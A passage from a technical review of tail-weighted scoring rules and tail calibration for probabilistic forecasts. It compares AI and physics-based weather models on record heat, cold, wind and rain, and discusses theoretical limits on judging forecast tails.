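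Replacing all outside points with one point is therefore the better default if the score should depend only on the region. Its weakness is a jump at the boundary. If the region is a total fall of at least 4, the point (12, −8) is on the boundary and stays where it is, but (12, −8.1) moves to the centre at (2, 2), more than 14 units away. When only the total matters, it is simpler to add up the values in each simulation and apply the ordinary twCRPS to the totals, which also avoids the jump.

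Allen, Bhend and colleagues generally recommend the vertically re-scaled energy score for forecasts of several quantities because it needs no transformation. When the region of interest has a sharp boundary, though, using this score is equivalent to moving every point outside the region to a single centre, usually the origin. A centre near the threshold worked better in the simulations, so the origin may not be the best choice.

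### Censored scores for whole paths

*Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* extends this approach to paths of several series over time. It represents each path by its signature, a list of statistics that describes the path's shape and the order of its movements. A kernel measures how similar two paths are by comparing their signatures, and the score uses this similarity in place of the distance used in the energy score.

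The method focuses on extremes by replacing ordinary paths with a single "pivot" path, the average path in the training data. This replacement, called censoring, can be gradual, so that a path with a weight of 0.3 counts 30% as itself and 70% as the pivot. The pivot must lie outside the region of interest, because otherwise ordinary paths would count as an extreme one.

The paper defines three kinds of region: paths that look unlike the training data, paths that offer an investor a good return for the risk, and paths where total demand makes a chosen capacity costly. It sets the boundary at a high percentile of the training data, usually the 95th, so the forecasts can't change it.

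They cite a 2026 paper by de Punder and colleagues to argue that threshold-weighted scores are generally not strictly proper within the region. But the formula for the expected twCRPS shows that it is strictly proper there when the region is everything above a single threshold. Other regions do cause problems. If the region is an interval between two values, the twCRPS also depends on how a forecast divides the remaining probability between the two sides. The stronger reason for the new score is that the twCRPS scores each time step separately, so it can't detect incoherent paths.

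Simulations suggest, but do not establish, that the censored score for unusual paths detects missing dependence over time better than the energy score does. When this dependence was removed from an otherwise correct forecast, the energy score stayed at 1.00 times the true forecast's score, while the censored score rose to 1.21 times. But the standard deviation of the censored result over five runs was about 0.2, roughly as large as the rise itself.

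They also tested whether each score picks the forecasting model that leads to the best decisions. For dividing money between currencies, the censored score built around investment returns picked the best model in 16 of 20 trials, and the CRPS and energy score never did. The 20 trials combine four levels of risk aversion with five random seeds, so they are far from independent. The censored score for unusual paths also failed in all 20. Its region, unlike that of the successful censored score, was not based on the investor's goal. For choosing computing capacity, the variogram score and the quantile loss picked the best model every time without censoring.

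Several models tied in the benchmark on demand, which the researchers attribute to batches in which no observed path entered the region. On such a batch, a model that also predicts no path entering the region scores zero. The twCRPS is likewise zero over a test period without large moves if the model predicts none, so a zero there is not evidence that the model can forecast large moves.

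## What tail-weighted scoring shows about weather models

Weather forecasting is a much better test of tail-weighted scores than forecasting a single share index, because thousands of places set local weather records each year.

AI weather models now often beat physics-based ones on average scores, but they might not do so in extreme weather. A physics-based model solves the equations of atmospheric motion, which still apply when the weather breaks a record. An AI model learns from a few decades of past weather, usually taken from ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather that combines old observations with a fixed version of ECMWF's physics-based model. The AI model might fail when a place gets hotter than it ever did in those decades.

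### The evidence that physics wins on records

In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four give a single value rather than a distribution. The study counted a value as a record if it was beyond anything in ERA5 for that place from 1979 to 2017. The AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin of the record.

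The journal version appeared in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

Several studies from 2026 reached the opposite conclusion. They tested different models from the earlier work, used distributions instead of single values, and scored all cases instead of only those where a record occurred. Some also used different data as the truth.

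### The same forecasts under different scores

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which Zhang co-wrote, isolates the effect of the score. It compares HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer AI model, Aurora, using single-valued forecasts from 708 starting times in 2022, one to ten days ahead. It scores every forecast against ECMWF's own analysis, the estimate of current weather from which ECMWF's forecasts start. Records are again defined relative to 1979–2017, separately for each place on land and calendar month.

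Over all cases, HRES is marginally best one day ahead, and Aurora is best for temperature at longer lead times. When the squared error covers only observed records, HRES is generally best for heat, cold and wind at every lead time. A threshold-weighted squared error, which like the twCRPS keeps every case, nearly reverses this ranking. With this score, HRES does much worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora is generally best, as it is for temperature over all cases.

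The paper's miss and false-alarm rates explain the reversal. The table converts these rates into counts per 100 heat records that occurred, combining all lead times.

| Model | Records forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES correctly forecast twice as many heat records as Aurora but raised nine times as many false alarms. A score that covers only observed records leaves out the false alarms (last column), which is another example of the forecaster's dilemma.

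The threshold-weighted squared error also isn't neutral, because it penalises false alarms more than misses. If the forecast is one degree below the threshold and the outcome one degree above, the penalty is 1. If they swap places, it is 3. This suits models trained to predict the mean, because they rarely forecast a record. A heat-warning service that fears misses more than false alarms could reasonably prefer HRES. The paper's 99% intervals for its scores are probably too narrow, because they treat neighbouring places and times as independent.

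Selection can also explain why the AI models' errors grew with the margin of the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that even a perfect forecast of the mean underpredicts the selected outcomes by more as the threshold rises, because a higher threshold removes the mildest of those outcomes while the forecast stays the same. If outcomes follow N(0,1) and the forecast is the true mean, zero, the forecast is too low by an average of 1.5 for outcomes above 1, 2.4 for outcomes above 2, and 3.3 for outcomes above 3.

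### Turning single values into distributions

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) convert each single-valued forecast into a distribution before scoring it. For each model, location and lead time, they take 702 forecasts with their outcomes and apply the recalibration that Arnold and colleagues use to measure miscalibration. Among distributions that preserve the order of the forecasts, this recalibration finds those with the lowest average CRPS on those outcomes.

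The threshold-weighted potential CRPS is the average twCRPS of these distributions. The same recalibration also minimizes the average twCRPS for any fixed threshold. When the threshold is a monthly record, Biegert and colleagues first subtract it from both the forecast and the outcome, so that every case has a threshold of zero.

Because the recalibration uses only the order of the forecasts, a model that is five degrees too cold every day gets the same potential score as one without that bias. This removes the advantage of a model trained on the data used as the truth, and the disadvantage of one whose training smoothed its extremes. It also removes errors that matter to anyone who uses the raw forecast, such as someone reading it in a phone app, although a forecaster who knows about the bias can correct for it.

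The potential score still penalises false alarms, but much less than scoring the raw forecasts would. The heat records in the table are an example. If we treat the forecasts as yes/no statements, each miss or false alarm has a Brier penalty of 1, which gives a total of 146 for HRES and 84 for Aurora. Only 35% of HRES's record forecasts came true, so recalibration turns "there will be a record" into a 35% chance of one. For Aurora, it becomes a 71% chance. After recalibration, the totals are 81 for both HRES and Aurora, 85 for GraphCast and 91 for Pangu-Weather.

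After recalibration, HRES's many false alarms no longer make it score worse than Aurora. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* finds the same pattern with a formal decomposition: the models contain similar information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather has the least, and most of the difference in scores comes from miscalibration. Under the potential score, HRES is no longer consistently ahead on the 2022 records.

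Biegert and colleagues applied the method to the three AI models that Zhang and colleagues had tested, using forecasts for 2020 on a global grid of 29,040 points. The thresholds were percentiles of ERA5 data from 1979 to 2019 and monthly records from the same period. The test period contained 28,490 heat records, 3,500 cold records, 7,320 wind records and 14,417 rainfall records, as well as records for air pressure. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. The models ranked in largely the same order at extreme thresholds as at ordinary ones.

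Differences between the models are much less certain at individual locations than in the global averages. In about 97% of the combinations of location, variable and lead time, no single model was significantly better than all the others for values above the 99th percentile, although every AI model significantly beat HRES in 3.4% of combinations. When scored against ECMWF's analysis, GraphCast still generally did better than HRES, but that version of GraphCast had been trained on data that included 2020.

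A potential score is also optimistic because the recalibration uses the same outcomes as the scoring. Heat records occurred at about a third of the locations, with an average of roughly three at each of those. If a location had only one record and the model's highest forecast relative to the threshold fell on that day, the recalibrated forecast would predict the record with certainty and receive a perfect score of zero.

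To see how close a real correction could come to the potential scores, Biegert and colleagues fitted distributions to data from 2018–2019 and applied them to 2020. Beyond the 99th percentile, Pangu-Weather generally still beat HRES, but for air pressure one day ahead, the scores were about six times as high as the potential scores. The test can't work for records because the fitted distributions contain only past values. They assign a new record zero probability, so every model gets the same score.

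### Ensembles beyond the record

AI models that issue ensembles need no such conversion. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored four of them (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and the small GenCast-mini) against ECMWF's 50-member ensemble on land in 2022. They started with the monthly records in ERA5 from 1979 to 2021 as thresholds, then raised them. A threshold's depth is its distance beyond the record, measured in standard deviations of the monthly extreme across years. For example, if a town's July record is 40°C and its hottest July temperature has a standard deviation of 1.5°C across years, a depth of two means a threshold of 43°C.

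There were 5,129 heat records, 1,665 cold records and 2,971 wind records. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles improved the twCRPS for heat records by 18–34%, and by 55–62% at a depth of two. Ten days ahead, they improved it by 2–10%, and by 26–46% at a depth of two.

Much of WeatherNext 2's growing advantage comes from avoiding false alarms, so it does not by itself show that the model extrapolates well. At a depth of two, ECMWF's ensemble predicted heat records about eight times as often as they occurred. WeatherNext 2 had a 61% better twCRPS over all cases, but an 18% worse CRPS on the 28 cases in which such extreme heat occurred. Some of ECMWF's false alarms may come from defining the records with ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from that of ECMWF's current model.

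The results for cold are better evidence that AI models can forecast unprecedented weather. On the 203 cold cases at a depth of two, WeatherNext 2's average twCRPS was 0.38 degrees, about half the ECMWF ensemble's 0.74. The results for wind are weaker. GenCast-mini was 29% worse than ECMWF's ensemble on wind records two days ahead, and U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse ten days ahead at a depth of two. Van Velthoven and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive because the cases are not independent.

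Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, with a finer grid and more formal tests. They compared WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen with ECMWF's ensemble, raw and after a statistical correction, over land in 2022. They set thresholds separately for each place, month and hour, ranging from the 90th percentile of ERA5 for 1979–2017 up to the record. There were 795,818 record cases with ECMWF's analysis as the truth.

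The table shows how much each forecast improved on ECMWF's raw ensemble. The temperature results are for forecasts three days ahead, from Wessel and colleagues, and the wind results are for forecasts two days ahead, from Van Velthoven and colleagues. Ranges in the tail column cover all thresholds from the 90th percentile to the record.

| Forecast | Average CRPS | Tail twCRPS |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2, temperature | 25% | 22–24% |
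| WeatherGen, temperature | 17% | 20% at the record |
| Corrected ECMWF ensemble, temperature | 14% | 11–12% |
| ArchesWeatherGen, wind | −19.5% | 18.9% at the record |
| U-Cast, wind | −18.6% | 16.1% at the record |

For temperature, the tail ranking is the same as the average ranking. For wind, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast are clearly worse than ECMWF's ensemble on average but clearly better on records, so anyone choosing a model for wind records by average CRPS alone would have chosen the wrong one.

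Wessel and colleagues computed 90% intervals by resampling five-day blocks. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score on records by 24%, with an interval of 23–26%. The AI models beat the raw ensemble significantly in every comparison. They also left fewer records outside the ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's raw ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. However, the corrected ensemble did just as well on this measure, at 9–16%.

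### The choice of truth

Weather centres don't know the exact temperature everywhere, so every comparison needs a dataset to stand in for the truth. Two such datasets, ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis, often disagree about extremes. Of the 622,799 heat records that Wessel and colleagues found in ERA5, only 317,268 were also records in ECMWF's analysis.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how much this matters by returning to single-valued forecasts for 2020. They selected 7,754 heat records from ERA5 and measured each model's typical error (the root mean squared error) two days ahead against both datasets, using the same forecasts and cases each time:

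| Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C |

HRES is the worst model in one column and the best in the other. In their main analysis, Zhang and colleagues judged HRES against ECMWF's analysis and the AI models against ERA5. In this table, that would mean comparing an error of 0.87 for HRES with errors of at least 1.42 for the AI models. HRES still performed best when they judged every model against ECMWF's analysis. For wind records, HRES had the smallest error against either dataset.

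Ensembles have the same problem. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, whose last training stage used ECMWF's analysis, lose most of their advantage on heat records when scored against ERA5. Three days ahead, ECMWF's raw ensemble even has a better Brier score for records than either model.

Weather stations are a more independent check, although both datasets use their measurements. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, while WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. This is the best evidence that the AI advantage on record heat is real, because neither model trained directly on the station data.

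### Why the studies disagree

Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because Biegert and colleagues got a favourable result for the same three AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Scoring only observed records has the clearest effect. When the forecasts and the truth were held fixed, HRES led consistently only under that kind of score.

Scoring only records hurts the AI models because their single values approximate the mean of the possible outcomes, while HRES is one simulated outcome. Wessel and colleagues found the same contrast within ECMWF's own system. On records, HRES was hotter than the mean of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of cases and had a much smaller error, although both come from physics-based models. When they compared only ensemble means on observed heat records, the typical error was 1.4–2.9°C for the AI models and 2.8–4.1°C for ECMWF's raw ensemble. Scoring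 only records therefore favours forecasts that run more extreme, which AI models' mean forecasts rarely do, and doesn't favour physics-based models as such.

The earlier finding therefore comes mainly from scoring single-valued mean forecasts only on observed records. For temperature, the choice of data used as truth also matters. No single study varies all these factors, so we can't say how much each contributes. The case for AI models is strongest for heat and weaker for wind. Zhang and colleagues are now testing probabilistic models too, according to Physics World.

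### Extreme rain in the United States

Rain is harder to score than temperature because a heavy shower can miss a weather station by a few kilometres. A detailed model that puts the shower slightly in the wrong place is penalised twice, for the false alarm and the miss, while a smooth model that forecasts no shower is penalised only for the miss.

*Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) reduces this problem by treating the grid values around a station as an ensemble. It compares a version of GraphCast with HRRR, a physics-based US model with a 3-kilometre grid. One GraphCast grid cell covers about the same area as 63 HRRR grid points, so the paper compares forecasts over areas of similar size. The models forecast six-hour rainfall totals at US stations up to 48 hours ahead, in 973 runs of each model between January 2022 and August 2024.

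The thresholds were the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of ERA5 rainfall at each station's location. If ERA5 matched the stations perfectly, rainfall at each station would exceed the lower threshold about ten times at each lead time, and the higher threshold about once.

HRRR, the physics-based model, had the better average CRPS at every lead time when the areas were similar. On the twCRPS beyond the 99th percentile, it was better only at short lead times. Beyond the 99.9th percentile, it was significantly better only at six hours, when both forecasts used the larger of two areas, about 63 by 81 kilometres. The ranking on average CRPS therefore doesn't hold in the tail. Loveday and Hertneky first averaged over stations to deal with dependence between places, then used 99% intervals that allow for dependence over time.

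GraphCast had the better twCRPS at every lead time when the comparison used only the nearest grid values. This is weak evidence that it forecasts extreme rain well. For a single-value forecast, the twCRPS is the absolute error after any forecast or outcome below the threshold is raised to the threshold. The median minimises expected absolute error, so whenever extreme rain has less than a 50% chance, any forecast below the threshold is optimal. A model that never forecasts extreme rain can therefore score well, and GraphCast forecasts heavy rain much less often than the stations record it.

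Loveday and Hertneky also corrected each grid value for its typical bias, an approach related to the potential CRPS. HRRR was still better at predicting extreme rain six hours ahead. From 24 hours on, GraphCast scored better when both models used the larger area, but the difference was not significant. HRRR's early advantage may come from its use of radar data, which show where rain is already falling when the forecast starts.

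## What no average score can show about the tail, and what to check instead

Tail-weighted scores can help a weather service choose between two models, but a nearly perfect average score doesn't guarantee that a forecast has the right tail. For any true distribution, we can construct a forecast that has a very different tail but an expected score as close as we like to the best possible. Taillardat and colleagues proved this for the weighted CRPS. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) extends the result to every proper score with finite expected values.

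### Hiding a heavy tail in a mixture

Let G be the true distribution and H any distribution with a heavier tail. The forecaster issues a mixture that contains a small share λ of H:

F = (1 − λ)G + λH.

Far enough out, the tail of F is mostly the tail of H, however small λ is. Brehmer and Strokorb show that the mixture's score is still almost perfect:

excess score of F when G is true ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × (excess score of G when H is true).

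The last factor doesn't depend on λ, so the excess goes to zero as λ does. The bound holds because the score is proper. If outcomes followed F, a share λ would come from H and the rest from G, and F would score at least as well as G on average. F's advantage over G on the outcomes from H would therefore have to make up for any disadvantage on the outcomes from G. That advantage can contribute only a little to the average, because the outcomes from H are only a share λ of the total and no forecast scores better than H on them on average.

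Under the CRPS the excess is smaller still, because the penalty is the square of a small probability. Suppose the truth is N(0,1) and the forecast is a mixture of 99% N(0,1) and 1% Student's t with 2 degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance. The expected CRPS rises by only 0.0000023, or 0.0004%, but the forecast implies a move beyond ±10 about once in 10,000 days, more than 10¹⁸ times the true frequency.

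The logarithmic score was very sensitive to missing jumps, but it doesn't help here because it barely penalizes a small amount of extra tail. The forecast's density is never less than 99% of the true density, so its expected logarithmic score is worse by at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01.

In their proof, Taillardat and colleagues instead use a forecast that is correct up to a high value u and has too light a tail beyond it. The excess CRPS is at most proportional to the square of the probability of exceeding u. Suppose daily changes follow a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and a forecaster moves all the probability beyond five standard deviations to exactly five. The expected CRPS rises by only about 0.000005 standard deviations, although the forecast now rules out moves that happen about once in 309 days.

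Brehmer and Strokorb also show that no score can reward a forecaster for honestly stating the tail index alone. Suppose such a score existed, and the true distribution was G with a small share of H mixed in, say one part in a billion. The correct answer would be the tail index of H, because H determines the far tail. But nearly all the outcomes come from G, and on those the tail index of G gets the better expected score. If the share of H is small enough, the tail index of G also gets the better expected score overall, even though it is wrong. Under mild conditions, the same problem remains even if the forecaster must also state any finite number of other quantities.

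### Does this matter in practice?

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* ends with the caveat that people rarely need the tail index itself. They use it to estimate something less extreme, such as the 99% quantile of losses or the average loss beyond that quantile. Proper scores exist for the quantile alone, and for the quantile and the average loss together.

*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* argues that the impossibility result isn't specific to extremes. Mixing a tiny share of a suitable second distribution into a forecast can also give it any variance while leaving its expected score almost unchanged. The 1% mixture above has infinite variance, for example, but nobody concludes that the CRPS is useless for judging a forecast's spread. The paper also argues that some shares are too small for any method to detect from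 the data, whether or not it uses scores. If a forecaster mixes in one part in a million of a heavy-tailed distribution, for example, we would expect only 0.005 outcomes from it in 5,000 days.

This is a good answer to the theorem, but it doesn't justify relying on average scores when the data contain evidence about the tail. In the example with jumps on 1% of days, a count of large moves would usually identify the forecaster who ignores them, years before the average CRPS does.

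Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores together does not overcome the limits of a single score. Suppose a collection of proper scores always included at least one that penalised a tail heavier than G's by some minimum amount, however small the share λ. Brehmer and Strokorb's bound then implies that the collection must give an unlimited penalty for the opposite error, forecasting G when the truth has a heavier tail.

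Such a collection would be no use for ranking imperfect forecasts, because a model whose tail is slightly too light and a model with no tail at all could both receive an unlimited penalty. A bank with only imperfect models to choose from could not use it to tell which is better.

### Looking at the distribution of CRPS values

Taillardat and colleagues suggest looking at how the individual CRPS values are distributed instead of averaging them. After a very large outcome, the CRPS is close to the outcome minus a constant that depends on the forecast. If the forecaster issues the same long-run distribution every day, the constant never changes, and the CRPS values on extreme days have the same kind of tail as the outcomes. A forecaster who can tell dangerous days from quiet ones gives them different forecasts, so the CRPS values are distributed differently.

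Their index measures this difference in four steps:

1. Compute the CRPS for every case.
2. Find a threshold above which the outcomes fit a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for excesses over a high threshold, and estimate its parameters.
3. Take the CRPS values from the cases above the threshold and measure how far their distribution is from the fitted Pareto, using the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which adds up squared gaps between the two.
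4. Convert the statistic into a p-value, do the same for the long-run forecast, and compute 1 minus the ratio of the model's p-value to the long-run forecast's.

The long-run forecast gets an index of 0, and values near 1 mean the model adds information about extremes. For six-hour rainfall in France, methods that modeled heavy rain with a tail from extreme value theory had a higher index than methods that didn't, whatever the threshold.

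The index is valid only for forecasts that are already calibrated in a strong sense, meaning that whenever the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow it. In a simulation with a million cases, a forecaster whose predicted values were 50% too large got the best index, ahead of the perfect forecaster. Users therefore need to discard miscalibrated forecasts before using the index, but according to Allen and colleagues, this kind of calibration is hard to check with diagnostic plots.

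A p-value is also a poor measure of how good a forecast is, because it shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate, even if the difference it tests for is modest. With enough data, every informative model would get an index close to 1.

### Removing the scale of the tail

The scaled CRPS keeps places with large errors from dominating an average score. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* extends this property to the threshold-weighted CRPS, so that forecasts for a town with heavy downpours don't count for more than those for a drier one.

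Let e(F) be the twCRPS that a forecast F would get on average if outcomes followed F itself. Up to constants that don't affect rankings, the scaled score is

twCRPS(F, y)/e(F) + log e(F).

If F's expected twCRPS under the true distribution is b, its expected scaled score is b/e(F) + log e(F). For a given b, this is smallest when e(F) = b, where it equals 1 + log b. The true distribution has e(F) = b and the lowest possible b, so the score is proper.

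Because the scaled score is proper, the impossibility result still applies to it. Scaling also doesn't necessarily make tail errors easier to detect. In the jump example with a threshold of 5 in either direction, suppose a forecaster gives jumps a 2% chance instead of 1%. The expected scaled score worsens by 0.19, which looks much larger than the 0.17% rise in the ordinary twCRPS. But the scaled score also varies much more from day to day, so the difference takes about 7,200 independent days to reach two standard errors, compared with about 3,300 for the ordinary twCRPS.

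The scaled score is much faster at detecting a forecaster who ignores jumps completely. For that forecast e(F) is about 0.0000001, so a single move of 6 produces a score of roughly nine million. If an ensemble has no members beyond the threshold, e(F) = 0 and the score is undefined. The scaled score is therefore best suited to models with a formula for their tails, such as the distributions that hydrologists fit to annual maximum rainfall.

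### Scoring the ratios of the largest observations

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, avoid the impossibility result by scoring each model's tail index instead of its full forecast. They divide each of the k largest outcomes by the (k+1)th largest. If the outcomes have a power-law tail with index α, these ratios approximately follow a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a ratio above x is x^(−α). Each model implies its own α, so they use a proper score, such as the CRPS or the logarithmic score, to find which model's Pareto distribution fits the ratios best.

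For example, suppose the six largest losses are 12, 9, 7, 6, 5 and 4. With k = 5, dividing the five largest by the sixth gives the ratios 3, 2.25, 1.75, 1.5 and 1.25. The average logarithmic score is 1.17 for a model with a tail index of 2 and 1.38 for one with an index of 3, so the heavier tail fits better. The best score comes from an index of 1.61, which is 1 divided by the average logarithm of the ratios. This formula is the Hill estimator, a classical way to estimate the tail index.

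Five losses are far too few for a reliable comparison, but a large k includes ordinary outcomes that don't follow the power law. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger therefore compute the scores for many values of k, look for a range in which the ranking is stable, and average the scores over that range.

This method makes heavy tails easier to find because its threshold rises as the sample grows, eventually reaching the part of the distribution where a small heavy-tailed component dominates. With a fixed threshold, that component might be hard to see. A component that has produced no outcomes in the sample still can't be detected.

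The method also ignores how likely large losses are, which a bank needs to know. Two models with the same tail index get the same score even if one gives large losses ten times the probability of the other. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger offer a version that scores each model's own distribution above the threshold instead of its Pareto limit, but this too ignores how often outcomes exceed the threshold. The theory assumes independent outcomes from one unchanging distribution, so it doesn't cover forecasts that change from day to day. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger tested outcomes of varying scale only in simulations, where the variation had little effect.

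The setting suits insurance claims better than daily returns. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger ranked five Pareto models on US bodily injury claims from car accidents. The ranking stayed the same when they split the claims by one policyholder characteristic, but a different split changed it. A single tail index may therefore be too simple even for these data.

### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose directly checking a model's forecasts of extreme outcomes against what happens. They split the check into two parts because a forecast can get the frequency of extreme events right and their size wrong, or the reverse.

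The occurrence ratio checks the frequency of large moves. It divides the actual number of outcomes above a threshold t by the expected number, which is the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts gave large outcomes too little probability.

For size, take each outcome y that exceeded t and compute

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

Here z is the forecast probability of an outcome of at most y, given that the outcome exceeded t. If the forecast has the sizes of the excesses over t right, the values of z spread evenly between 0 and 1. Many values near 1 mean that the excesses were larger than forecast.

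Allen and colleagues combine both parts in one plot. For each u between 0 and 1, it shows the number of exceedances with z at or below u, divided by the expected number of exceedances. A tail-calibrated forecast gives a line close to the diagonal, and the height of the line at u = 1 is the occurrence ratio. Tail calibration requires the line to match the diagonal in the limit as the threshold rises, so we draw the plot for several thresholds and see whether the line moves towards the diagonal or away from it.

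The forecaster who ignores jumps fails this check clearly. The table shows the expected results for rises in 5,000 days:

| Threshold | Rises beyond it | Rises the forecast implies | Occurrence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 134 | 114 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 26 | 7 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 17 | 0.2 | 110 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.001 | 10,800 |

The sizes are wrong too. Among rises beyond 3, about 66% have a z above 0.99, when only 1% should.

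A forecast can pass the usual calibration check and still fail in the tail. In one of Allen and colleagues' examples, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to predict an even spread from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 2. The two errors cancel, so over all cases the outcomes fall below each forecast quantile exactly as often as they should. But half the forecasts give a 50% chance to values above 1, which never occur.

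Checking occurrence alone isn't enough either. A forecaster might predict turbulent days as often as they happen, but on random dates. The average forecast probability of a large move is then right, so the occurrence ratio is 1. But large moves come mostly on turbulent days, when this forecaster is usually predicting calm, so the moves are larger than forecast.

Tail calibration doesn't measure how informative a forecast is. Suppose jumps occur only on a recognisable tenth of days, when the chance of a jump is 10%, and a forecaster says 1% every day. For moves beyond 5, the occurrence ratio over all days is 1. Allen and colleagues recommend grouping the cases by information available in advance and repeating the check in each group. Here the ratio would be about 10 on the days when jumps can occur and practically zero on the others.

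Tail calibration doesn't show which of two miscalibrated forecasts is better. It works best alongside a proper score, which can rank the forecasts but doesn't show what is wrong with them.

### Heavy rain in Europe

Allen and colleagues tested the method on 81,548 pairs of one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts and outcomes from 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They compared ECMWF's 51-member ensemble, a smoothed version of it, and two statistical corrections. One correction used a logistic distribution, whose tail is fairly light, and the other used a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which can have a heavier tail. The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles.

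Both corrections were well calibrated over all cases. The logistic correction had an average CRPS about 1% better than the GEV correction, but its tail was clearly too light, while the GEV correction stayed close to the diagonal. A weather service choosing by average CRPS would have picked the correction with the worse tail.

At 10 and 15 millimetres, statistical tests rejected every method except the GEV correction with p-values of practically zero, for both occurrence and size. The GEV correction's own results were mixed:

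| Threshold | p-value for occurrence | p-value for size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

At the usual 5% level, the GEV correction fails one of the two tests at every threshold. The tests treat all the cases as independent, but one storm can bring heavy rain to dozens of stations on the same day, so the p-values are probably too small. If the tests accounted for this dependence, the GEV correction might pass, but the other methods would probably still fail.

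In an appendix, Allen and colleagues report a less favourable result from setting each station's threshold from its own climate. The forecasts of occurrence became more reliable, but no method correctly predicted the sizes of the excesses, and the corrected forecasts had tails that were too light. There is therefore strong evidence that the logistic tail is too light, but the evidence that the GEV tail is right depends on how the thresholds are set.

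### Fifty events, perhaps ten episodes

All these methods need extreme events, and even a long test has few. For example, 5,000 daily forecasts cover about 20 years of trading and include 50 events beyond the 99th percentile. Large moves cluster, so these 50 might come from only ten separate episodes of five moves each.

Suppose a model implied 30 such events and 50 occurred. If events were independent, the count would vary by about √30, or 5.5, and the model's shortfall would be 3.7 standard errors, which is strong evidence against it. If events come in groups of five, the count varies by about 12, and the shortfall is only 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be luck.

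Checks on size also have less power when there are few excesses. With 50 independent excesses, the usual test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) rejects a forecast at the 5% level only if the plotted line is at least about 19 percentage points from the diagonal at some point. With ten, the gap must be at least about 41 points.

The Diebold–Mariano test can allow for some of this dependence through its standard error, σ̂/√n, where σ̂² is the variance of the daily score differences plus twice the sum of their covariances at gaps of one day, two days and so on. If bad days for one model tend to follow each other, the covariances are positive, σ̂ grows and the evidence weakens.

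The user has to decide how many gaps to include. Lerch and colleagues describe two common choices. One includes only gaps shorter than the forecast horizon, which means none for one-day-ahead forecasts. The other includes gaps up to the fourth root of the sample size, with less weight on longer ones. For 5,000 days this covers about a week, but market turbulence can last for months.

Block resampling handles longer spells more simply. It divides the test period into blocks of, say, 20 trading days, which gives 250 blocks, then draws 250 blocks at random, allowing repeats, and computes the difference between the two models' average scores on the drawn days. Repeating this a few thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval. Drawing whole blocks keeps the days of a turbulent spell together. One draw might contain five of the ten episodes and another might contain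 fifteen, counting repeats, so the interval reflects how much the result depends on a few episodes.

Both models must use the same resampled blocks. With several stocks, each block should include all of them, because one crash can hit them all on the same day. Blocks shorter than a typical episode make the interval too narrow, while very long blocks leave too few to resample. Whatever the block length, ten episodes provide less information than fifty.

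### When tail weighting makes the test worse

Lerch and colleagues found that a tail-weighted score often doesn't increase the test's power, which is its probability of detecting a real difference in the tail.

Lerch and colleagues first re-examined an earlier simulation that seemed to favour weighting, and found that the unweighted logarithmic score did as well or better when given the same larger samples. Outcomes followed N(0,1), and the test compared the correct forecast with a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the same variance. The weighted scores covered only values below a threshold, and their tests gained power as the threshold became more extreme. But the simulation also increased the sample so that five outcomes were always expected below the threshold, which requires about 220 days for a threshold of −2 and about 3,700 for −3.

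The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains much of this. If one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares the sums of their log densities over all the outcomes, which is equivalent to comparing their total logarithmic scores. Weighting discards some of that information.

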